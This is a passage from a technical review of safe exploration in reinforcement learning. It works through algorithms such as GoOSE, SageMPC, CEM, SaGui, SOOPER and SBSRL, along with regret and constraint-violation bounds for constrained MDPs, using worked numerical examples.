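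ES² can let exploration continue for a long time because it treats every state in the optimistic set as safe. A second rule, P-ES², also accounts for how likely each state is to be safe. If the outside square has a 50% chance of being safe, its highest possible reward of 6 counts as 3, and the agent stops at once. The paper reports that P-ES² performed better than ES² in tests on random 20-by-20 grids. Unlike ES², P-ES² does not guarantee that the final policy is close to the best one, because the agent may abandon a valuable square that is safe. SNO-MDP's low reward in the Martian test by Murali and colleagues illustrates the risk of stopping early.

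Neither rule makes the agent less safe, because the pessimistic set is valid whenever the agent stops. But until it stops, the agent still travels to the most uncertain expander, even if that takes it away from the goal. Early stopping therefore saves only the measurements at the end of the search.

### The same limit with or without a goal

None of these methods guarantees that knowing the goal will save any particular amount of exploration. The proof that SageMPC finishes in a limited number of measurements shows why.

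Let e be the model's standard deviation at the place where the agent is about to take a measurement, and let k be the degree of caution. The gap between the bounds is at most 2k × e. SageMPC takes a measurement only where the gap is at least ε, so

ε² ≤ 4k²e²

The measurement provides an amount of information

i = ½ ln(1 + e²/σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The model's scale is set so that e is never above 1. Because the logarithm's curve flattens as it rises, it lies above the straight line between its end points, which gives

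e² ≤ 2i / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

Substituting this into the first inequality gives

ε² ≤ C × k² × i, where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

Every measurement therefore has to provide at least ε²/(Ck²) of information. The total is limited, however, because nearby places resemble each other and later measurements increasingly repeat what earlier ones showed. Let G be the most information that any N measurements on the map could provide. The caution factor k grows as data accumulate, so its final value is the largest. Adding up N measurements gives

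N × ε² ≤ C × k² × G

The proof assumes that k²G grows more slowly than N, which holds for the usual Gaussian process models on a bounded map. The left side of the inequality therefore eventually exceeds the right, so the largest N that satisfies it is the limit on the number of measurements.

For example, noise of σ = 0.1 gives C ≈ 1.73. Suppose k stays at 2 and G equals ln(1 + N), a growth rate invented for this example. The agent then takes at most 136 measurements with ε = 0.5 and at most 731 with ε = 0.25, so being twice as precise could take more than five times as many measurements.

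This proof relies only on the rule that each measurement must be taken where the gap is at least ε, not on the goal's location. The agent follows that rule whether it is mapping everything or heading for a target, so the paper uses the same limit in its theorems for full coverage and for goal-directed exploration. A search with a goal can end well before the limit, but the theorems don't quantify the saving. They could hardly guarantee one on every map, because on some maps the only safe route to the target is the last place the agent looks.

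The other guarantees have the same gap. GoOSE's limit on measurements holds for any ranking of the uncertified states, including a useless one, so a bad ranking can waste time but cannot make the agent unsafe or keep it searching forever. ASE's limit grows with the number of states and actions in the whole environment, and *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* states that this limit doesn't capture the benefit of guided exploration. The theorem for SNO-MDP with ES² allows poor performance until the stopping test succeeds, but doesn't predict when that will be.

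SageMPC's analysis does improve on GoOSE's in another way, because its formula for the limit leaves out the number of states the agent can safely reach. GoOSE's formula includes that number, so dividing the same ground into smaller squares raises its limit.

A goal also changes the guarantee, from a map of everything the agent can safely learn about to the agent settling somewhere at least as good as any place it could reach with a safety margin of ε. Each measurement trip has a maximum duration, so the agent's total regret is bounded and its average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/t as the running time t grows.

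Both guarantees require a vehicle that can approach the edge of the known area and turn back. The paper gives the example of a pendulum that can turn in only one direction. By the time the pendulum is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision, so no method could explore the whole safe area without risk.

### Savings on simulated maps

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeMDP on 800 random grid worlds, 100 at each of eight sizes from 20 by 20 to 90 by 90 squares. Each world had a starting point and a target. SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE to find a first safe path.

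They then used terrain data from 16 sites on Mars, with four start-target pairs at each site. The maps were 100 to 150 squares on a side, and each square was 10 metres wide. The slope limits were the same as in the SafeMDP test. Before exploring, the program received 1,000 noisy measurements from random points on each map to tune its Gaussian process. On a real mission, such data could come from satellite images.

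| Algorithm | Samples to first path | Exploration cost | Computing time per iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeMDP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

SEO is an older algorithm that takes the task into account when it explores, but it may fail to find a path even if one exists. Its exploration cost was about an eighteenth of GoOSE's, because SEO is designed to keep that cost low, while GoOSE is designed to take few samples. For a slow rover with plenty of computing power, SEO could be the better choice despite its weaker guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could reduce its exploration cost by giving lower priority to states far from the rover.

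On the Mars map, GoOSE needed 3.3 times fewer samples than SafeMDP, compared with ten times fewer on the invented map. But the experiment stopped counting SafeMDP's samples once it happened to find a path, so the saving over full coverage was probably larger. On the other hand, some of GoOSE's advantage may come from its safe set growing faster, rather than from knowing the goal. The published figures don't separate these two effects.

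GoOSE also needed fewer measurements in tasks without movement, where the program had to find the highest point of an unknown function without trying an unsafe setting. In tests on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables, GoOSE approached the best safe setting faster than SafeOpt and another algorithm, StageOpt, both of which measure the edge of the safe set even when the best setting is well inside it. The difference was greater with two variables, where the safe set has a longer edge and more of that edge is irrelevant to the task.

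The ASE experiments provide the most direct evidence on unsafe states. They used two small environments with random outcomes. In one, the agent jumps between five islands surrounded by dangerous squares. In the other, a platform game, it can slip off the edge of a platform. Each algorithm ran five times and could use the analogies. The table gives the average number of unsafe states the agents entered.

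| Algorithm | Islands | Platform game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

R-Max explores every state and action, while MBIE explores only those that could lie on the way to the goal. Neither has a safety rule. MBIE entered about 98% fewer unsafe states than R-Max on the islands and 85% fewer in the platform game, so broad coverage led to far more danger in these environments. But the two algorithms also differ in other ways, and dangerous actions had a negative reward, which gave a reward-seeking agent a reason to avoid them. Even with that negative reward, MBIE entered more than 80 unsafe states in each environment, and it might have entered more if the danger had been recorded only as a separate cost.

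Versions of R-Max and ε-greedy restricted to the safe set entered no unsafe states, just like ASE, so once the agent had a safe set, broad coverage only slowed it down. The researchers measured this delay by counting the steps on which an agent chose an action noticeably worse than the best safe one. ASE took far fewer such steps than any other safe algorithm, including a version of ASE without its guidance, which enlarged the safe set in every direction. Comparing ASE with this version isolates the effect of the goal better than comparing GoOSE with SafeMDP, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

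SageMPC could in principle provide a similar comparison, since the same program can either map an area or head for a target. The paper tested these as separate tasks, each with 40 runs, four in each of ten random environments. In the mapping task, the simulated robot covered the whole safely reachable area without a violation and was scored on how quickly it did so. In the goal task, it reached the best safe position and was scored on its average regret. The two scores are in different units, so they don't show how much exploration the goal saved.

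Planning each measurement from the robot's current position, instead of returning to the start first, made both tasks faster. Measuring only at expanders helped a good deal when the robot had to map everything, but not much when it had a target, because a robot heading for a target already measures mostly near the edge of the safe set.

Three further simulations used a car that could not turn on the spot and had to plan curved paths around obstacles it had not yet detected. In the first, the car reached its target through a cluttered area. Knowing the goal saved very little exploration in the second, where a large obstacle stood between the car and its target. The car needed 146 measurements and explored almost the whole area before it got round the obstacle, because each untested detour kept the target in the optimistic set. In the third, the target was unsafe. The car ruled it out and stopped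 at the best place it could reach, leaving part of the area unexplored because nothing there could have brought it closer to the target.

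## How do deep reinforcement learning agents balance coverage, task and safety?

SafeMDP, GoOSE and SageMPC track which places are safe. That works when a state is a square on a map or the position of a car, but a robot with dozens of sensor readings has far too many possible states to check this way. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead. One network chooses the agent's actions, and others, called critics, predict its future reward or cost. The critics also make predictions for states that never came up in training, but these can be badly wrong without warning.

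### Counting unsafe steps

Researchers often test such agents in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019. *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) uses two of them. In PointGoal, a simple robot has to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a vase and several hazardous areas. In CarButton, a car has to press the right button while avoiding the wrong one, fixed hazards and moving obstacles. The state consists of 36 numbers in PointGoal and 56 in CarButton.

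A step has a cost of 1 if it involves an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. An unsafe step does not end the episode. The usual safety requirement is a CMDP's limit on the average cost per episode. With a limit of 25, an agent that drives through a hazardous area for 20 steps in every episode counts as safe.

### Spreading out without a task

Yang and Spaan's algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), gives the agent no task at all. The agent looks for the policy that solves

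maximise H(ρ) subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where ρ describes how the agent divides its time among the states and H is entropy, which is highest when the division is even. The right-hand side is the usual limit on expected cost.

Suppose a robot spends 100 steps in a building with four rooms. If it spends 25 steps in each room, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it spends 97 steps in one room and one step in each of the others, the entropy is only about 0.17, although the robot has visited every room in both cases. Entropy is a stricter measure than coverage because it also depends on how evenly the agent spreads its time.

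Now suppose that one of the rooms is hazardous, with a cost of 1 per step, and that the limit is 5. A robot that avoids the hazardous room and divides its time evenly among the other three has an entropy of about 1.10. If it spends 5 steps in the hazardous room and divides the remaining 95 evenly among the others, its entropy rises to about 1.24. The best policy uses all 5 permitted steps, because the objective rewards time in any room the robot has rarely visited. The cost limit caps the time spent in the hazardous room, but only a limit of zero would keep the robot out.

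Computing entropy exactly would require a model of how often the agent visits every state. CEM instead samples visited states and measures the distance from each one to its k-th nearest neighbour. Large distances mean that the agent has visited a wide range of states.

Like many CMDP algorithms, CEM enforces the limit with a multiplier on cost, ω. After each batch of episodes, the program subtracts the limit from the average cost and adds a small multiple of the result to ω. With a multiple of 0.01 and a limit of 25, an average cost of 65 raises ω by 0.4, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The program then updates the policy to raise entropy minus ω times cost, keeping each update small enough that the agent's pattern of visits changes only a little.

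Yang and Spaan compare the undiscounted cost of a whole episode with the limit. They give the example of an electric vehicle, whose battery loses as much charge to a late detour as to an early one. They use discounted costs for the policy update because undiscounted totals over long episodes vary too much from one episode to the next.

CEM cannot keep the agent safe from the start, because ω rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. It is designed to produce a final policy that explores widely within the limit.

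Yang and Spaan tested CEM on the two Safety Gym tasks and three simpler ones, with ten runs each. CEM was the only method that explored well and ended within the safety limit. MEPOL, which maximises entropy without a cost limit, explored strongly in every task but broke the safety limit. The other two methods were versions of a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, with a cost limit. One rewarded only varied actions, and the other also rewarded reaching states far from their neighbours. Both learned safe policies but failed to spread out in the two Safety Gym tasks and in a simple navigation task. Varied actions don't guarantee wide coverage, since a robot that steers at random may stay close to where it started.

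In the three simpler tasks, maps of the visited states show that MEPOL's agent covered both the safe and the dangerous areas, the actor-critic agents left parts of the safe area unvisited, and CEM's agent covered the safe area well. The maps are more informative here than the entropy scores, because an agent can raise its entropy by visiting unsafe states. MEPOL's high scores therefore don't show that it explored the safe area better than CEM did.

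### A guide for tasks that come later

A policy that explores safely but without a goal is not much use by itself. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues use such a policy, which they call the safe guide (SaGui), to protect and teach a second agent.

The guide trains in a simulator or laboratory where unsafe steps are acceptable. It observes costs but no task reward. Under a cost limit, it earns reward for the distance it moves at each step and for varying its actions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explicitly reward exploration, and a robot driving in circles could earn as much as one crossing new ground. In practice, the guide covered a larger area than a guide that learned only to vary its actions.

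When a task arrives, a second policy, the student, learns to perform it. The student's reward for each action is

task reward + β × ln(probability that the guide would take the same action)

where β is a safety weight that rises while the student exceeds the cost limit and falls once it is safe. Suppose the guide would take one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. The logarithms are about −0.7 and −4.6. With β = 2, the student loses 7.8 points more for the action that the guide avoids, so it mostly imitates the guide. With β = 0.1, the difference is only 0.4 points, and the task reward can easily outweigh it.

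The guide can also take control. In each episode, the student acts until a step has a cost above zero, and then the guide acts until the episode ends. This suits Safety Gym, where a single unsafe step uses up only a little of the allowance. It would not help a robot at the edge of a cliff, because the guide takes over only after the first mistake.

The experiments used three navigation tasks built with Safety Gym. The easiest had one hazard in a fixed place, and the hardest had eight hazards and a vase, all placed in new positions before each episode. SaGui kept the average cost within the limit throughout the student's training in all three. EGPO was the only other method to do so, but it relied on an expert that had already learned the task, and its student was not safe without that expert. Agents that learned from scratch broke the limit early, and in the hardest task they never became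 safe.

Pre-training a single policy and then adapting it to the task made the agent no safer, apparently because the policy adapted badly to a new reward. Reducing the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule also failed in the two harder tasks. Training was safe when the guide collected all the data, but the student didn't learn a good and safe policy. The student eventually learned one if it collected all the data itself, but it broke the limit early in training. Switching control after the first unsafe step avoided both problems.

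The student stayed safe with either the wide-ranging guide or the more stationary one, but needed less experience to reach a high reward with the wide-ranging one. Yang and Spaan tested the effect of the guide's exploration more directly by using three different exploration policies as guides for PointGoal and CarButton.

| Guide | Reward compared with learning alone | Safety while learning the task |
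| --- | --- | --- |
| MEPOL, which explores safe and unsafe areas | High reward sooner | Hardly better than learning alone |
| Soft actor-critic, which explores little | Lower | Safe |
| CEM, which explores within a cost limit | High reward sooner | Safe |

The safety comparison isn't entirely even, because Yang and Spaan did not let the MEPOL guide take control after an unsafe step. That was reasonable, since an unsafe policy is poorly suited to restoring safety, but it gave the students with safer guides extra protection. The reward results are easier to interpret. A guide that had explored widely helped the student find the goal, even though the guide had been trained without information about that goal.

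Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in its training environment is also safe in the new task if its observations include everything that affects cost and the new task's cost limit is no stricter. The proof no longer applies if a new kind of hazard appears. Their results also leave out the guide's own training, which may involve many unsafe steps. A laboratory that uses one guide for fifty tasks only has to train it once, but for a single task it might make more sense to train the student directly in the simulator.

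### A safety policy that overrules the explorer

SaGui's guide must both explore and stay safe, whereas *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses a separate policy for each job. The exploring policy learns to reach any goal position it receives, and the safety policy learns only to bring the machine back to a stable condition. The safety policy takes over when the risk becomes too high, judged by whether it could still recover the machine. García and Fernández's agent also handed control to a safe baseline, but based only on whether a state was familiar.

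The experiments used two simulated machines that fail quickly under random actions. One is a cart that has to balance a pole while moving to goals along a 4.8-metre track. The other is a drone that has to fly to goals inside a box without tilting too far. An episode ends if the cart leaves the track or drops the pole, or if the drone exceeds one of its limits.

The safety policy trains first, in a simulator that can place the machine in any starting condition. It earns 1 point for every step in a set of stable states and 0 elsewhere, and a point's value falls by 1% for each step that passes before it is earned. If the machine needs T steps to become stable and then stays stable, its total is 100 × 0.99ᵀ. A critic that predicts this total also predicts the recovery time. A total of 74 means about 30 steps, and a total of 49.5 means about 70. The critic predicts a range of possible totals,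 and the switching rule uses the average of the lowest 10%.

For the cart, the safety policy takes over from the exploring policy when the predicted recovery time exceeds 70 steps. It returns control only when the exploring policy's next action would leave a recovery time below 30 steps. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues chose a stricter limit for returning control because they trusted the exploring policy less than the safety policy.

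Predicted recovery time alone can be misleading. If the machine can no longer recover, the true time is infinite, but a neural network's predictions change smoothly between states, so it may predict a finite time close to that of a nearby safe state. A second set of critics therefore predicts how close the machine will come to its limits. On the cart's track, this measure is −1 in the middle and 0 at either end. If its predicted peak is above −0.1, the safety policy takes over whatever the predicted recovery time. This threshold is reached 2.16 metres from the middle, where the outermost goals lie, so the rule is likely to interrupt approaches to those goals that might overshoot.

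The two limits on recovery time strongly affected the balance between safety and exploration in the cart task. Coverage here means the share of randomly chosen goals that the agent reaches.

| Steps at which the safety policy takes over | Steps at which the exploring policy resumes | Mistakes | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 | None in any run | Very poor |
| 70 | 30 | 0 to 27 per run | About 70% |
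| 70 | 70 | Far more | Better |

A goal-reaching agent with no safety policy reached about 98% of the goals, but made far more mistakes than the safer agent. Most of the goals that the safer agent missed were near the ends of the track, where the safety policy tended to turn the cart back. Some of the lost coverage therefore resulted directly from avoiding danger.

The drone lost much less, reaching almost as many goals as the ordinary agent, though its results varied more between runs. It made at most 7 mistakes in a run of a million steps. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so each run had at least 2,000 episodes and the drone failed in at most 0.35% of them. The cart's worst run had 27 mistakes in at least 1,000 episodes, or at most 2.7%. The drone was safest with the same limit for both handovers, whereas the cart did best with two different limits. An engineer would probably have to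 tune the limits again for each new machine.

Every mistake with the cart happened while the safety policy was in control. The program had detected the danger but switched to that policy too late. The number of mistakes depended heavily on how well the safety policy was trained. The researchers trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three runs. One had no mistakes in any run, while another had more than 25 in its worst run.

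In a typical failure, the critics disagreed sharply just before the mistake. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety policy had little training in that situation. The exploring policy has different aims, so it leads the agent into situations that were rare in the safety policy's training. The researchers suggest using the disagreement as an extra warning and continuing to train the safety policy while the agent explores.

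### Should the safe set grow before the task begins?

Methods that learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, rely heavily on disagreement between networks. They train several networks on the same data. Where the networks' predictions differ, the model's prediction is uncertain, so the agent has something to learn but also a reason to be careful.

ActSafe, whose cautious planning kept two small simulated systems safe during exploration, uses this uncertainty in two stages. It first ignores the task and collects data where its model is most uncertain, as long as it can do so safely. This expands the set of policies it can show to be safe. It then looks for the highest-reward policy in that set.

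A robot needs to certify some new routes as safe, because if it only looks for reward among the routes it has already certified, it may never take a safe shortcut.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, argue that a separate expansion stage wastes computation and exploration, because the agent has to learn a policy that has nothing to do with its task. The agent may also earn very little until that stage is over. Their algorithm, SOOPER, pursues the task and expands the safe set at the same time. In each episode, it looks for the policy that solves

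maximise E[Σ γᵗ(r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ × u(sₜ, aₜ))]

where γ is the discount factor, r is the task reward and u is the model's uncertainty about what the action will do. The weight λ is the sum of two terms, one for learning about reward and one for expanding the safe set.

In a hypothetical example, the agent's choice between three routes depends heavily on λ. It can take a familiar route, an aisle it has never entered, or a corridor that probably leads to a dead end.

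| Route | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score with λ = 2 | Score with λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar route | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 12 |
| New aisle | 7 | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Probable dead end | 1 | 4 | 9 | 17 |

With either weight, the agent tries the aisle first. Suppose the aisle turns out to be worth 14 and its uncertainty falls to 0.5. With λ = 2, the aisle scores 15, still above the dead end, so the agent keeps using it and never visits the dead end. With λ = 4, the aisle scores 16, which is below the dead end's score, so the agent goes to the dead end next. A large enough bonus makes SOOPER close to a broad explorer. With an expansion stage like ActSafe's, the agent would visit both unfamiliar places before pursuing any reward.

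SOOPER relies for safety on a cautious prior policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the prior. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the prior takes over. Suppose the limit is 10, ignoring discounting. If the cost so far is 4 and the estimated cost to come is 5, the sum is 9 and the agent takes the action. If the figures later become 5 and 6, the sum is 11 and the prior takes over.

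The agent plans its policy inside the world model, where unsafe actions do no harm. A simulated run ends whenever the rule would hand control to the prior, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more than the prior would. In an experiment without these endings, the agent still had high costs in two tasks because it could not learn from simulation when the prior would take over.

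Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER keeps expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability, and that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that in every state the prior is at least as safe as the best allowed policy. It also assumes well-calibrated estimates of the model's uncertainty, which the neural networks in the experiments aren't guaranteed to provide.

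The experiments support the safety claim well. Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulations that differed from the final environment, where SOOPER then continued learning. It stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks, which included Safety Gym and a simulated racing car, and achieved at least as much reward as every other method that stayed within the limit. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal, SOOPER achieved roughly twice the reward of the prior policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training in all five runs.

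These results provide little evidence about whether expanding first is wasteful, because none of the three baselines in the main experiments has a separate expansion stage. The baselines were SAILR, which also falls back on a safe policy, and two general methods for solving CMDPs.

Another experiment suggests that prior knowledge of the task matters a lot. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a Safety Gym task, which made it harder to find. SOOPER learned the task when it started from a policy trained on the larger goal. When it used that policy only as a fallback and had to learn the task from scratch, it did not succeed within 200 episodes. The uncertainty bonus was evidently not enough without some prior knowledge of how to reach the goal.

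### Exploring only when the task teaches too little

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) agree that a separate stage of pure exploration can sacrifice reward, but they criticise SOOPER's bonus. If λ is too large, the agent may explore irrelevant regions, and if it is too small, it may settle for a poor policy too early. Their algorithm, SBSRL, replaces the bonus with a minimum on the total uncertainty a policy must encounter. The agent chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among the safe policies that meet this minimum. If the safe policy with the highest predicted reward overall already meets it, the agent does no extra exploration.

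SBSRL checks safety by drawing M possible models of how the system moves, rather than by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the cost. It accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays below the limit by at least a small margin in every model. If at least one model is close enough to the real system, the policy is safe on the real system too.

The required number of models follows from a short calculation. Suppose each model has at least a probability p of being close enough. The chance that none of the M models is close enough is then at most (1 − p)ᴹ. To keep this chance below δ, the program needs

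M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

In the proof, p equals e^(−nq), where n is the number of variables in the state and q depends on how complicated the motion could be and how close the match must be. With invented values of q = 1.5 and δ = 0.05, a system with two variables needs 59 models, and one with ten needs nearly 10 million. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models are enough in practice, but the proof's guarantee does not apply to a program that uses fewer.

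In two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL kept its cost within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only in the average model broke the limit in both tasks. The researchers then used a small group of neural networks to control a real racing car, starting from recorded drives. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so hard impacts counted for more than light ones, unlike in Safety Gym. SBSRL improved on the initial policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit in three runs, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

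Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL on the pendulum task against two versions of ActSafe that expand first, one spending its first three episodes on pure exploration and the other its first five. SBSRL reached a near-optimal policy sooner than either. The exploration threshold made little difference in SBSRL's first episode, because the policy with the highest predicted reward was already informative enough.

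This supports Wendl and colleagues' complaint, but only in one small task with five runs per method. Some of the difference is also built into the comparison, since an agent that ignores the task for five episodes will usually get little reward in them. Five poor episodes matter in a run of 20 but would hardly matter in a run of 5,000. The two algorithms also check safety differently, which may have affected how quickly they learned. Yarden As, ActSafe's first author, is also an author of both later papers, so the comparison at least comes from a group familiar with ActSafe.

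Pursuing the task from the start may also postpone broad exploration rather than avoid it. If all three invented routes are safe and the uncertainty threshold is 3, SBSRL sends the agent into the new aisle first, because the familiar route isn't uncertain enough and the aisle is predicted to give more reward than the dead end. Once the agent knows the aisle, only the dead end is still uncertain enough, so the agent has to go there next.

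The algorithm stops only when no safe policy would reach the threshold. Its proof of near-optimal reward depends on this stopping rule, because by then the model is accurate for every policy in the safe set, including those that don't help with the task. A higher threshold would end the search sooner but weaken the guarantee. In this example, ActSafe would visit the same two unfamiliar places, but with SBSRL the agent can earn reward during the search, and an engineer who stops the search early is more likely to have a useful policy.

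## What do the theorems say exploration under constraints must cost?

Theorems can establish limits that a comparison of SBSRL and ActSafe can't, since a better algorithm might need much less exploration than either. An upper bound caps what a given algorithm can lose, and a lower bound is a loss that no algorithm of a certain kind can avoid on every problem. Most of the known bounds apply to a CMDP with S states, A actions and K episodes, each with H steps and the same starting state. They usually omit constant factors and logarithms, so they describe how losses grow rather than how large they are in a given task.

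### Safe episodes that hide unsafe ones

Just as regret adds up lost reward, cumulative violation adds up cost above the limit. If Cₖ is the expected cost of the policy the agent uses in episode k, and d is the limit, there are two ways to add up the excess:

signed violation = Σ (Cₖ − d)

positive violation = Σ max(0, Cₖ − d)

In the signed sum, an episode below the limit cancels an equal excess in another episode, while in the positive sum it counts as zero. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) defines both and notes that with the positive sum, an agent can't make up for early violations by staying below the limit later. Regret also has a signed and a positive version, because an agent that breaks the limit can collect more reward than the best allowed policy.

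Suppose the cost limit is 10, and the best allowed policy earns 10 points at a cost of 10. A risky policy earns 12 points at a cost of 16, and a cautious one earns 8 at a cost of 4. A robot alternates between the risky and cautious policies for 100 episodes. Its signed violation and signed regret are both zero, although it exceeds the limit by 6 in every second episode. Its positive violation is 300 and its positive regret is 100. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of alternation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* to argue that signed bounds give little assurance of safety during learning.

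Even the positive sum can miss violations, because Cₖ is an average. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the same two policies, its expected cost in each episode is exactly 10, so its positive violation is zero. Yet it still runs the reckless policy about half the time. A guarantee of "zero violation" in a CMDP is therefore weaker than it sounds, and some of the algorithms that offer one do choose between policies at random in this way.

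In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) could bound the positive sums for algorithms that solve the whole constrained problem before each episode, but only the signed sums for algorithms that adjust a multiplier on cost, as many deep learning methods do. They suspected that this difference was real and not a weakness of their proof.

Müller and colleagues explain this by oscillation. The multiplier rises while the policy is unsafe, until the policy becomes overcautious, then falls until the policy is unsafe again. The average over all episodes approaches the best allowed policy, but the individual policies may not. In a simulated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, a standard multiplier method kept breaking the limit during training. Changing its learning rate altered the speed of the oscillations but not their size.

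To dampen the swings, Müller and colleagues shrink the multiplier slightly at every update and reward the policy for varying its actions. They prove that positive regret and positive violation then both grow no faster than K^0.93. If the positive violation is V, at most V/x episodes can exceed the limit by x or more. Ignoring constants, a bound of K^0.93 therefore allows up to about 380,000 of a million episodes to exceed the limit by at least 1, while a bound of √K allows up to 1,000. The method did better in simulation than its bound suggests, but the simulations used settings chosen by trial instead of those in the proof.

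*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) improves on both rates. With its method, positive violation stays almost constant as the number of episodes K grows, while positive regret grows as K^(5/6), or about 100,000 for a million episodes.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

The algorithms that plan before each episode differ mainly in how they treat uncertainty. Suppose an agent has tried an aisle a few times and estimates its cost at 0.4, give or take 0.3. OptCMDP, one of the algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analysed, plans as if the cost were 0.1, and is equally optimistic about reward. The agent therefore never rules out the best allowed policy by mistake, but it will accept some unsafe policies until it has enough data to reject them.

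OptCMDP's regret and violation both grow as √K. The error in an estimate shrinks as 1/√n after n visits, so the total error over those visits is at most

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n

For one state-action pair visited n times, the total is at most 2√n, which is 20 for 100 visits and 200 for 10,000. If the agent divides N visits equally among M pairs, the total across all pairs is at most M × 2√(N/M) = 2√(MN). Learning about four times as many pairs can therefore double the loss, even with the same number of visits overall.

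*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) keeps the optimism about reward but replaces optimism about cost with pessimism. Its algorithm, also called DOPE, would plan as if the aisle's cost were at least 0.7, plus a margin for uncertainty about where each move leads. A policy that stays within the limit under these pessimistic estimates should also stay within it in reality.

Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from trying unfamiliar actions, because they have the widest margins of error. DOPE therefore adds a reward bonus to those actions and assumes the most favourable transitions the data allow. An unfamiliar action becomes more attractive but uses up more of the cost budget. Since a policy can choose actions at random, the agent may take such an action only some of the time.

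At the start, the margins are so wide that no policy might pass the pessimistic test. DOPE therefore has to be given a safe baseline policy and that policy's expected cost. The slack is the difference between this cost and the limit. DOPE runs the baseline until the uncertainty about its cost is smaller than the slack. If that uncertainty is 40/√n after n episodes, a slack of 4 requires 100 episodes, a slack of 2 requires 400 and a slack of 1 requires 1,600. Halving the slack quadruples the number of episodes, which matches DOPE's bound of S²AH⁴/slack² for this initial period.

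Slack also limits how much the agent can explore afterwards. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe an earlier algorithm, S-OPS, that makes this easy to see. Before each episode, S-OPS chooses at random between the baseline and a new policy. The probability of choosing the baseline is

(w − d)/(w − b)

where w is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost and b is an upper limit on the baseline's cost. With d = 10 and w = 16, a baseline that costs 4 lets the agent try the new policy in half of its episodes. A baseline that costs 8 reduces this to a quarter, and one that costs 9.5 to about 8%. The expected cost stays within the limit in each case, but an agent with little slack spends most of its time repeating what it already knows.

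Zuo and Stradi point out that the baseline's slack, g, may be much smaller than G, the largest slack of any policy. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a more cautious policy while staying within the limit. It finds one with a slack of at least G/2 in about 1/(gG) episodes, then uses it as the new baseline. With g = 0.1, G = 2 and K = 10,000 episodes, the bound is 1,000 for S-OPS (√K/g) and 55 for MA-OPS (√K/G + 1/(gG)). Both figures leave out the size of the environment.

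They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that stays within the limit in every episode can improve on this dependence on K, g and G in their setting, where rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. The search for a better baseline ignores the task reward and may not bring the agent closer to its goal at first, but it can still be worthwhile because it lets the agent explore more freely later.

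| Algorithm | Main assumption about safety | Regret | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OptCMDP | An allowed policy exists | SH²√(AK), positive | SH²√(AK), positive |
| Standard multiplier methods | Some policy has slack | Order √K, signed | Order √K, signed |
| Damped multiplier method | Some policy has slack | Order K^0.93, positive | Order K^0.93, positive |
| DOPE | The agent knows a safe policy and its cost | SH³√(AK)/g | None, with high probability |
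| MA-OPS | The agent knows a safe policy and an upper limit on its cost | √K/G + 1/(gG) | None, with high probability |

Bura and colleagues' simulations suggest that the bounds are only a rough guide to performance. One task was to stream video without letting the buffer run empty, while using a fast but costly service at most half the time. OptCMDP learned quickly but broke the limit. OptPessLP, an earlier pessimistic algorithm, kept to the limit but stayed with its baseline for so long that it hardly explored. DOPE also kept to the limit and learned much sooner. Less cautious baselines leave less slack, which raises the bound, but DOPE's regret fell slightly when Bura and colleagues used them. A less cautious baseline probably earns more reward while the agent is using it.

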